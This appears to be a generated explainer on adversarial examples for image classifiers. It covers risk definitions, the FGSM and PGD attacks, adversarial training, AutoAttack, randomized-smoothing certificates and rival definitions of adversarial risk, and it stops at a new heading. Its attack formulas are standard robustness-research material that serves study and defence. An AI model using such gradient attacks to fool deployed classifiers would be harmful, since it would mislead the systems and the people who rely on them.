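# Adversarial risk and standard classification risk: definitions, the accuracy trade-off, and the costs and benefits of adversarial training

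## What are adversarial perturbations, and what two risks are being compared?

A classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is often too slight for a person to notice, and it can cause errors even in classifiers that make very few mistakes on ordinary inputs. A classifier's standard risk is its error rate on unaltered inputs, and its adversarial risk is its error rate when an adversary may first alter each input slightly.

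### Standard risk

Both rates presuppose a data distribution, meaning a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input written as a list of numbers (pixel values, for instance) and y is its label. For a classifier f,

standard risk = Pr[f(x) ≠ y],

the chance that f gets a fresh pair wrong. Nobody can observe the distribution itself, so researchers count errors on test data that the model did not see in training. They usually report one minus that figure, the clean accuracy.

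Some errors are unavoidable. If a certain smudged digit is a 3 in 60% of cases and an 8 in the rest, every classifier gets it wrong at least 40% of the time. The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label for every x, so it has the lowest standard risk possible for the distribution. It can choose the label for each x separately, because the best label depends only on the label probabilities at x.

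Practitioners train a classifier by minimising a smooth surrogate loss rather than the error count. The error on each example is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent, which moves a model's parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, cannot use it. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. When the model is wrong, p is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. A model with a tiny average cross-entropy therefore has a tiny error rate too.

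### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a trained image classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label. The exact search is hard, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. This produced adversarial examples for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen pictures of quite different things "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

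Random noise has a much weaker effect than this. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read them, but a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations also worked across networks to some extent. Images built to fool one small MNIST network produced an error rate of 6.6% in a larger one, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors.

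A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function of many inputs, many tiny changes that all push the output the same way add up to a large one. This explanation is correct for linear models, as the arithmetic below shows, but more doubtful for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their explanation is still used despite this doubt.

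### Norms, budgets and adversarial risk

Researchers call a perturbation δ "small" if its norm is at most a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 (only loosely a norm) is the count of numbers that changed.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the customary perturbation budgets for images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Screen colours run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

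With norm and budget fixed, adversarial risk in its common form is

adversarial risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

Adversarial risk is the average, over pairs (x, y), of the worst loss the adversary can cause with any δ within the budget. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that at least one allowed δ makes f output something other than y. Because the formula takes the maximum inside the average, the adversary sees each input and can choose a different δ for each. The adversary can always leave the input unchanged, so adversarial risk is never below standard risk. The two are equal at ε = 0, and increasing the budget cannot lower adversarial risk.

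Two choices in the formula are debatable. First, it uses the original label y as the correct answer, which assumes that no change within the budget alters it. Other definitions don't assume this. Second, it limits the adversary to a ball around x. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write the same expression with a general set of perturbations, which could include rotations or shifts of the image, and they think the right set depends on the application.

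Adversarial risk is also harder to minimise than standard risk, even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. The label f assigns at x matters for every data point within ε of x, so decisions at neighbouring points interact, and the labels can't be chosen one point at a time as they are for the Bayes classifier.

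### Attacks, and training against them

An attack is a procedure for the inner maximisation. A neural network's loss is a complicated function of the input with many separate peaks, so attacks use gradients to increase it. The calculation that gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters can also give it with respect to the input. That gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

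The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one such step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where L is the surrogate loss and θ stands for the model's parameters. Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, with pixels running from 0 to 1, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

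Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α and returns to the allowed set after each move:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied how well PGD works by running it on a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points in the allowed set. The runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss, but the loss values there were very similar. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

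Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Each round of training has two parts:

1. The inner attack runs PGD on a batch of training images against the current parameters, and so produces perturbed images.
2. The outer update computes the gradient of the loss on those perturbed images with respect to θ, and moves θ to lower it.

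The second part needs justification because the worst δ changes whenever θ does. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient taken at the worst δ is a valid direction for lowering the maximum. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the adversarial loss still fell steadily. Training also takes more computing time, since every update needs several extra gradient calculations.

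Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into training before this formula existed. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation this required by using FGSM, and their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That drop overstates the method's benefit. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that models trained this way stayed vulnerable to attacks with several steps. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget was large, a network trained on FGSM examples learned to handle only those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD then became the standard method.

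For standard risk, minimising a well-chosen surrogate also minimises the error count, at least with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Convex surrogates, which are mathematically convenient, do not in general have this property for adversarial risk, though Dobriban and colleagues prove that they do in certain settings with linear classifiers.

### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from certificates

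An attack produces particular perturbations, and the loss at any one of them cannot exceed the maximum over all allowed perturbations. The error rate under attack is therefore only a lower bound on adversarial risk, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty.

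The gap can be much wider than that. Suppose a model multiplies all its output scores by a large constant. Its answers do not change, but the probability it gives to the correct label rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to 0, so PGD makes no progress and the model looks robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 defence with this flaw. An attack on its cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, close to the 81.30% on clean images. A broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

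That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a fixed test that needs no tuning. It consists of four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size
- the same procedure on a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all

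An input counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, and for 13 of those the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They presented it as a minimum requirement for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It has since become the usual test of robustness. On RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

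AutoAttack still gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, and it doesn't show how loose that bound is. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, with no way to tell which from the test. Their own combinations of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under ℓ2 budgets. They also object to testing at a single ε, because robust accuracy falls as the budget grows and the curves of two models can cross. When they varied ε for CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ2 norm, 17 defences moved by five or more places in the ranking.

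Finding the best possible attack on a given classifier is generally intractable, as *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes. For some classifiers, however, one can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction at x. Such a proof is called a certificate. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at budget ε is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and therefore gives an upper bound on adversarial risk.

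The best-known technique is randomized smoothing, as formulated in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier, which returns the label f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. If f gives that label with probability p, above one half, then no perturbation of ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the safe radius is about 1.16. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so in practice one samples the noise many times and uses a conservative statistical estimate of p, as *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes. The guarantee then holds with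 high probability instead of with certainty, and it covers only the smoothed classifier, not f.

Using both kinds of bound sometimes narrows the true value to a small range. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its adversarial risk on the test set must therefore lie between 6.04% and 6.68%. Bounds this close are unusual. For CIFAR-10 at large budgets, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences were well behind what adversarial training seemed to achieve.

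### Linear classifiers, where the worst case has a formula

For a linear classifier no search is necessary. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights. It is right when y(w·x + b) is positive. A perturbation δ changes this quantity by y(w·δ), so the adversary wants w·δ to be as large as possible in the direction opposite to y. The most that a budget of ε can achieve is ε times the dual norm of w, which is by definition the largest value of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Hence

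worst-case score = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_dual,

and the adversarial risk is the probability that this number is negative.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary moves every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm, the dual of ℓ∞. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best move is along w, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. Under an ℓ1 budget, the adversary changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

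Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the ℓ∞ case, for which FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation. On a linear model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with 1.6% error, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. Inputs with many features are so vulnerable because the sum of the absolute weights grows with the number of features while ε stays fixed.

For example, let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let there be 100 independent features, each Gaussian with mean 0.3y and variance 1. This is the weakly informative part of a construction by Tsipras and colleagues, with numbers filled in. The sign of any one feature disagrees with y about 38% of the time. The classifier predicts y from the sign of the sum of all 100 features.

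The sum multiplied by y has mean 100 × 0.3 = 30 and variance 100, so its standard deviation is 10. The classifier errs when this Gaussian variable falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so the standard risk is Φ(−3), about 0.13%.

With an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, an adversary can lower the score by up to 100ε, because all the weights are 1 and their absolute values sum to 100. The standard deviation stays at 10.

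| Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Mean of the worst-case score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Φ(−3) ≈ 0.13% |
| 0.15 | 15 | Φ(−1.5) ≈ 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | Φ(0) = 50% |
| 0.6 | −30 | Φ(3) ≈ 99.87% |

A shift of 0.15 is small compared with a feature's standard deviation of 1, but it multiplies the error rate by about fifty. With a shift of 0.3, the classifier does no better than random guessing. With a shift of 0.6, the altered features are indistinguishable from unaltered features of the opposite class.

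Nearly all of the increase in error comes from the direction of the shift. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.15 at random, the moves mostly cancel and the error rate is about 0.15%, hardly above the standard risk. The increase also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 budget of 0.15 lowers the score by only 1.5, because the Euclidean length of the weights is 10, and the error rate becomes Φ(−2.85), about 0.22%. To raise the error rate as much as the ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 does, the ℓ2 budget must be 1.5, which is the Euclidean length of a perturbation that moves all 100 features by 0.15.

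## What exactly should count as an adversarial perturbation?

In the 100-feature example, a shift of 0.6 gives an input of one class the features of the other. The classifier then predicts the label that normally goes with those features, but this counts as an error under the formula for adversarial risk, which uses the original label. Researchers disagree about whether it should count as an error. They use several definitions of adversarial risk, which give very different numbers for some classifiers.

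### Three labels to compare the prediction with

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions by which label they compare with the classifier's prediction on the altered input. Let f be the classifier, c(x) the true label of an input x, and x′ an altered input within distance ε of x.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
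| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

Under each definition, the risk is the probability that a random x has at least one x′ within ε that meets the condition. The corrupted-instance definition, or more plainly the label-based definition, is the usual formula for adversarial risk, with c(x) as the original label. Under the third definition, the adversary succeeds by moving x into the error region, which is the set of inputs that f mislabels. At ε = 0, the prediction-change risk is zero, while the other two equal the standard risk.

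The three definitions agree under two assumptions. The first, initial correctness, is that the classifier is right before the change, or f(x) = c(x). The second, truth proximity, is that no change within the budget alters the true label, or c(x′) = c(x). Truth proximity alone makes the label-based and error-region conditions identical, and adding initial correctness makes the prediction-change condition identical to them too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that accurate classifiers and small perturbations nearly satisfy both assumptions, so the three definitions tend to be close in practice.

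The three risks differ most for a perfect classifier. If f = c everywhere, the error-region risk is zero at every budget, because f mislabels nothing. The other two risks are equal and may be large, because a perturbation can move any input near the border between two classes across it, and f then correctly changes its prediction.

### A case where the definitions diverge

Diochnos and colleagues measured the disagreement on a problem simple enough to analyse completely. An input is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true rule c is a monotone conjunction, which outputs "yes" when every bit on a given list is 1 and "no" otherwise. The classifier f is another conjunction with its own list. Distance is the number of bits that differ. Diochnos and colleagues calculated robustness, the average number of bits an adversary must change to succeed, instead of fixing a budget.

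Write |f| and |c| for the lengths of the two lists. The results are:

- under prediction change, robustness is |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|)
- under the label-based definition, it lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2
- under the error-region definition, it lies between one sixteenth of the shorter list's length and that length plus one, unless f = c, when it is infinite

The |f|/2 arises because a random string has 0s in about half of the positions on f's list, and all of those 0s must become 1s before f outputs "yes". The length of the true list does not affect this value.

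They then trained classifiers on strings of 100 bits with FIND-S, a textbook algorithm. It starts with all 100 bits on the list and removes a bit whenever a "yes" example has a 0 there. When the true list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes". The 7,232 training examples almost never included one, so the algorithm nearly always kept all 100 bits. The resulting classifier labels practically every string "no" and is almost always right.

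An adversary must change about 50 bits to defeat this classifier under the prediction-change and label-based definitions, but about 10 are enough under the error-region definition. A random string has roughly ten 0s among the 20 bits that determine the true answer, and turning those into 1s makes that answer "yes" while f still outputs "no". The classifier is then wrong, but its prediction has not changed and still matches the original label, so this error does not count under the other two definitions.

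The size of the gap depends on how the classifier was trained. A second algorithm, which used at most eight bits at these settings, produced lists shorter than the true one. For true lists of 20 to 99 bits, its three robustness values were almost the same. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees, without further assumptions, that x′ is misclassified.

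### Requiring the reference classifier to keep its answer

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) begins with a different objection to the label-based definition. If two inputs lie within ε of each other and have different true labels, a classifier that gets both right has to change its answer between them, and the label-based formula counts that change as a failure.

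Their remedy is to name a reference classifier g, such as human vision, and to make its answers part of the definition. Their Definition 1 says that a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is adversarial for f if three conditions hold:

1. f(x) = g(x), so the model was right before the change.
2. g(x + δ) = g(x), so the reference classifier keeps its answer.
3. f(x + δ) ≠ g(x), so the model is wrong after the change.

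Definition 2 turns this into a risk:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with g(x + δ) = g(x) of ( 1{f(x + δ) ≠ g(x)} − 1{f(x) ≠ g(x)} ) ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. If f is already wrong at x, the second term is 1. The first term can't exceed 1, and the adversary can reach 1 by changing nothing, so the difference is 0. If f is right at x, the second term is 0, and the difference is 1 exactly when an adversarial perturbation exists.

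The average is therefore the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but an adversary can make it misclassify. It measures the excess over the standard risk, whereas the usual adversarial risk includes both. A model with a standard risk of 10% and an excess of 5% errs on 15% of inputs when an adversary can only make changes that leave g's label the same. Suggala and colleagues subtract the ordinary errors because they regard a mistake on an unaltered input as a standard error, whatever an adversary might do to that input. They want to train on a weighted sum of the two risks, and the weight then applies only to the extra errors that perturbations cause. They prove that the two risks do not conflict when the reference is a Bayes classifier.

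An x′ that meets their three conditions is also adversarial under all three of the older definitions, if c and g are the same. The converse fails in several ways:

| What happens between x and x′ | Prediction change | Label-based | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label stays, right answer becomes wrong | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| True label changes, model correctly follows | yes | yes | no | no |
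| True label changes, model keeps its old, once correct answer | no | no | yes | no |
| True label stays, model gives the same wrong answer throughout | no | yes | yes | no |
| True label stays, wrong answer becomes right | yes | no | no | no |

Suggala and colleagues remove the penalty for a classifier that changes its prediction to match a change in the true label, but they add no penalty for one that fails to do so. Their definition would therefore miss the ten-bit attack on the FIND-S classifier, just as the prediction-change definition does.

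### The 100-feature example under each definition

In that example, the Bayes classifier predicts the sign of the sum of all 100 features. If we also take it as the ground truth, so that c = g = f, the 0.13% of inputs whose drawn label differs from its prediction count as label noise.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the adversary can move the sum by up to 30, which is also the mean of the sum when y = +1. The adversary can therefore change f's answer if the sum starts between −30 and 30, which happens with probability Φ(0) − Φ(−6), or almost exactly 50%. The label-based risk is also 50%, as calculated before. The error-region risk is zero because f and c never differ. The risk defined by Suggala and colleagues is also zero, because no perturbation can change f's answer without changing g's.

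For comparison, a second classifier adds up only the first 50 features, while the ground truth stays the same. Its sum has mean 15 and standard deviation √50, about 7.1, so its standard risk is Φ(−2.12), or 1.7%.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Prediction change | Label-based | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all 100 features | 0.13% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
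| Sum of the first 50 | 1.7% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 48% |

Prediction change and the label-based definition do not distinguish the two classifiers. The other definitions do, as the case y = +1 shows. In half of all such cases, the sum of the first 50 features starts below 15. The adversary can then push that sum below zero and raise the other 50 features to keep the full sum positive, which changes the prediction but not the true label. Excluding the 1.7% of inputs that were misclassified before any perturbation leaves about 48%. In a further eighth of cases, the first 50 features add up to more than 15, but all 100 add up to less than 30. The adversary can then make the full sum negative, which changes the true label, but cannot change the prediction. Adding this eighth to the original half brings the error-region risk to 62.5%.

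*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses a graded version of the same idea, limiting how far x′ may move along the signal direction. In this example, moving along that direction changes all the features equally. Lowering 50 features and raising the other 50 by the same amount does not move the input along it, so the limit allows this attack. The attack on the full sum depends entirely on such movement, so the limit restricts it.

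Whether the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk is better described as 50% or zero depends on what the input features represent. If they are a patient's test results and someone tampers with them, the patient's condition stays the same and the classifier misclassifies half the patients. The task in this case is to recover the original input's label from a corrupted copy, hence the name "corrupted instance". If the features fully define the object, as with a drawing that people read as a 3 or a 5, then changing them enough produces a member of the other class, and the classifier is right to label it as such.

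### Do perturbations within the usual limits change what people see?

For images, the label-based definition is safe if truth proximity holds, and user studies can test whether it does. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people recruited online to classify 25 images each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a neural network but not people, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people as well. To make these last images, a member of the team edited digits by hand for the ℓ0 study. For the other studies, the team used gradient attacks designed to lower the images' structural similarity to the originals, a rough measure of how alike two images look.

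| Data and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ size 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are people's average accuracy. Limiting the norm of a perturbation doesn't guarantee that it preserves an image's label. But the CIFAR-10 budgets in this study are large. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an ℓ2 length of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

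There is less evidence at the customary budget of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks of this size on one defence. When a lecture audience saw the attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from, they agreed with the attack's target label. That suggests truth proximity can fail for some images at 8/255, but a lecture demonstration can't show how often.

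Images that look alike can also be far apart under these norms. Sharif and colleagues give two CIFAR-10 examples of an image that has been slightly shifted or rotated. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values change, and at least one changes by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Both pictures look much the same as before, but the changes far exceed any perturbation budget in use.

### Models that ignore a change that matters

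Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes to an input that alter its true label but not the model's prediction. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, and the familiar kind sensitivity-based. The ten-bit attack on the FIND-S classifier is invariance-based.

They argue that the two kinds are linked because no single perturbation budget rules out both. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of x. Norms don't match human perception, so some other image with the same label as x usually lies further away than ε\*(x). If training makes the model's output constant for perturbations up to a budget below ε\*(x), the model may still mislabel that more distant image. If the budget is above ε\*(x), the model must give the old label to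 an image that now belongs to another class.

Testing this on MNIST required digits that people would read differently after a small change. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the other classes for the most similar digit, allowing slight rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21% of the images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, with a success rate of 88% at 0.4.

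An undefended network agreed with the new human label on 33% of the images that had changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at the same budget agreed on none of them. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than a network with no defence.

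Certificates don't protect against this. One published defence has a proof that at least 87% of MNIST test images keep their correct label under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its predictions matched the original label 96% of the time and the label people gave the altered image 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its predictions matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the label-based risk, and truth proximity fails for many images at a budget of 0.4.

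Such a model can still score well on ordinary test data, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened and the test set contains nothing like the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the model learns features that predict the label in the dataset but not in handwriting generally. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and remains one under perturbations of 0.4. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks' labels match people's more often, but networks with large perturbation budgets still matched them less often than an undefended network did.

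All the measurements are on MNIST, which they chose because it was the only image task where networks had become robust to sizeable perturbations. For ImageNet, they cite a perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual budget, that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) looks for very large changes to an input under which a model keeps its originally correct answer.

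### Choosing a definition, and finding a reference

Prediction change requires no labels, so it suits questions about stability, and randomized smoothing certifies this property. On its own it is a poor target, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has a prediction-change risk of zero.

The label-based definition needs only a test set's labels, so attacks, benchmarks and adversarial training use it. The error-region definition is closer to what people usually mean by a mistake, but it needs the true label of every altered input. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, prefers the label-based loss for this reason, and warns that papers using different definitions can seem to contradict each other when they don't.

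The definition of Suggala and colleagues has the same difficulty. To find the worst permitted δ, an attack has to check whether the reference classifier's label has changed. If the reference is a person, even one check per image would require 50,000 human judgements per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, and an attack with several steps would need more. Suggala and colleagues left the design of such a training method to future work, proposing either algorithms that query the reference as a black box or an approximate reference, such as a large network trained on plenty of data from a related domain.

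A network is a doubtful substitute for human judgement, however, because it has adversarial examples of its own. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that even robust ImageNet models can differ markedly from people in how they categorise images. People are not a perfect reference either, because some altered images are too confusing for anyone to label. Tramèr and colleagues include a separate class for these inputs.

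One could instead keep the label-based definition and replace the norm with a distance that matches perception, so that images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had the distance and one labelled example of each class could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

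### The label-based risk as error on a shifted distribution

Pydi and Jog (2022) explain in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that even the label-based definition needs some care to be mathematically sound. If there are two classes, 0 and 1, and A is the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, then an adversary can cause an error on an input of class 0 exactly when some point of A lies within ε of it. The set of all inputs within ε of some point of A is called the expansion of A, and the risk for class 0 is the probability that an input of class 0 falls in this set.

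Only measurable sets have probabilities. These are usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets in countably many steps. Pydi and Jog prove that a Borel set can have an expansion that is not Borel, in which case the formula has no value. One fix is to include every input whose distance from A is at most ε. This always gives a measurable set, but it can include inputs from which the adversary only just fails to reach A. For example, if A is the set of positive numbers, the point −ε is at distance ε from A, but a move of ε takes it only to 0, which is not in A. The other fix is to enlarge the family of measurable sets. In ordinary Euclidean space the Lebesgue measurable sets are enough, and if the two classes have probability densities, both fixes give the same risk. The problem doesn't arise when A is an open set, as it is for a network that outputs 1 when a continuous score is positive.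 Pydi and Jog consider the issue harmless for applied work but say that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs.

They also show that the label-based risk is an ordinary error rate on a different distribution. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at most ε if one can turn the first into the second without moving any probability mass further than ε. This is the same restriction that applies to an adversary who perturbs inputs one at a time. For a distribution μ and a decision region A, under the measurability conditions above,

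max over μ′ within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of μ of μ′(A) = μ(expansion of A).

The label-based adversarial risk therefore equals the standard risk on the worst pair of class distributions within that distance. Other Wasserstein distances limit a kind of average movement, so they would let an adversary move a few inputs very far.

In the 100-feature example at ε = 0.3, the adversary can shift both classes until every feature has mean zero. The classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier can have a label-based risk below 50%. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls a classifier with the lowest possible label-based risk an adversarial Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier and a classifier that answers +1 to every input both qualify, since each has a label-based risk of 50%, but their standard risks are 0.13% and 50% respectively.

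## Does a low standard risk bring a low adversarial risk?

A low standard risk does not guarantee a low adversarial risk, although a low adversarial risk does guarantee a low standard risk. A classifier can classify every ordinary input correctly and still misclassify all of them after a small change to each. Adversarial risk here means the label-based kind unless another definition is named.

### The boundary error

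Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial risk into two parts. The boundary error is the probability that a classifier f is right about x but gives a different label to some input within ε of x. Then

adversarial risk = standard risk + boundary error.

To prove this, take any pair (x, y) and check which of the quantities it adds to:

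- If f(x) ≠ y, the adversary succeeds by doing nothing. The pair adds to the standard risk and to the adversarial risk.
- If f(x) = y and f gives the label y to everything within ε of x, the adversary fails. The pair adds to neither.
- If f(x) = y but f gives another label to some x′ within ε, the adversary succeeds by moving x to x′. The pair adds to the adversarial risk but not to the standard risk, and such pairs are exactly the ones that make up the boundary error.

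In the 100-feature example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the adversarial risk of 6.7% consists of a standard risk of 0.13% and a boundary error of about 6.5%.

The boundary error can take any value from 0 up to one minus the standard risk. In Zhang and colleagues' extreme example, the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between −1 and +1 in stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier never errs on an unaltered input. But every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so both the boundary error and the adversarial risk are 100%. If only 30% of the data lies in such stripes and the rest is far from any boundary, the Bayes classifier still makes no errors on unaltered inputs but has an adversarial risk of 30%.

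The identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for every classifier and every distribution. It does not imply that one part must grow when the other shrinks, and for some classifiers a single change reduces both. Like prediction-change risk, the boundary error is zero for a constant classifier, so it is a poor target by itself. Under the error-region definition, the Bayes classifier in the striped example has zero adversarial risk.

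The identity shows why test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Standard risk depends only on which side of the decision boundary the data points fall on, while the boundary error depends on how far they are from it. Zhang and colleagues based the TRADES training method on this split, with a separate loss term for each part.

### Nearly optimal classifiers with high adversarial risk

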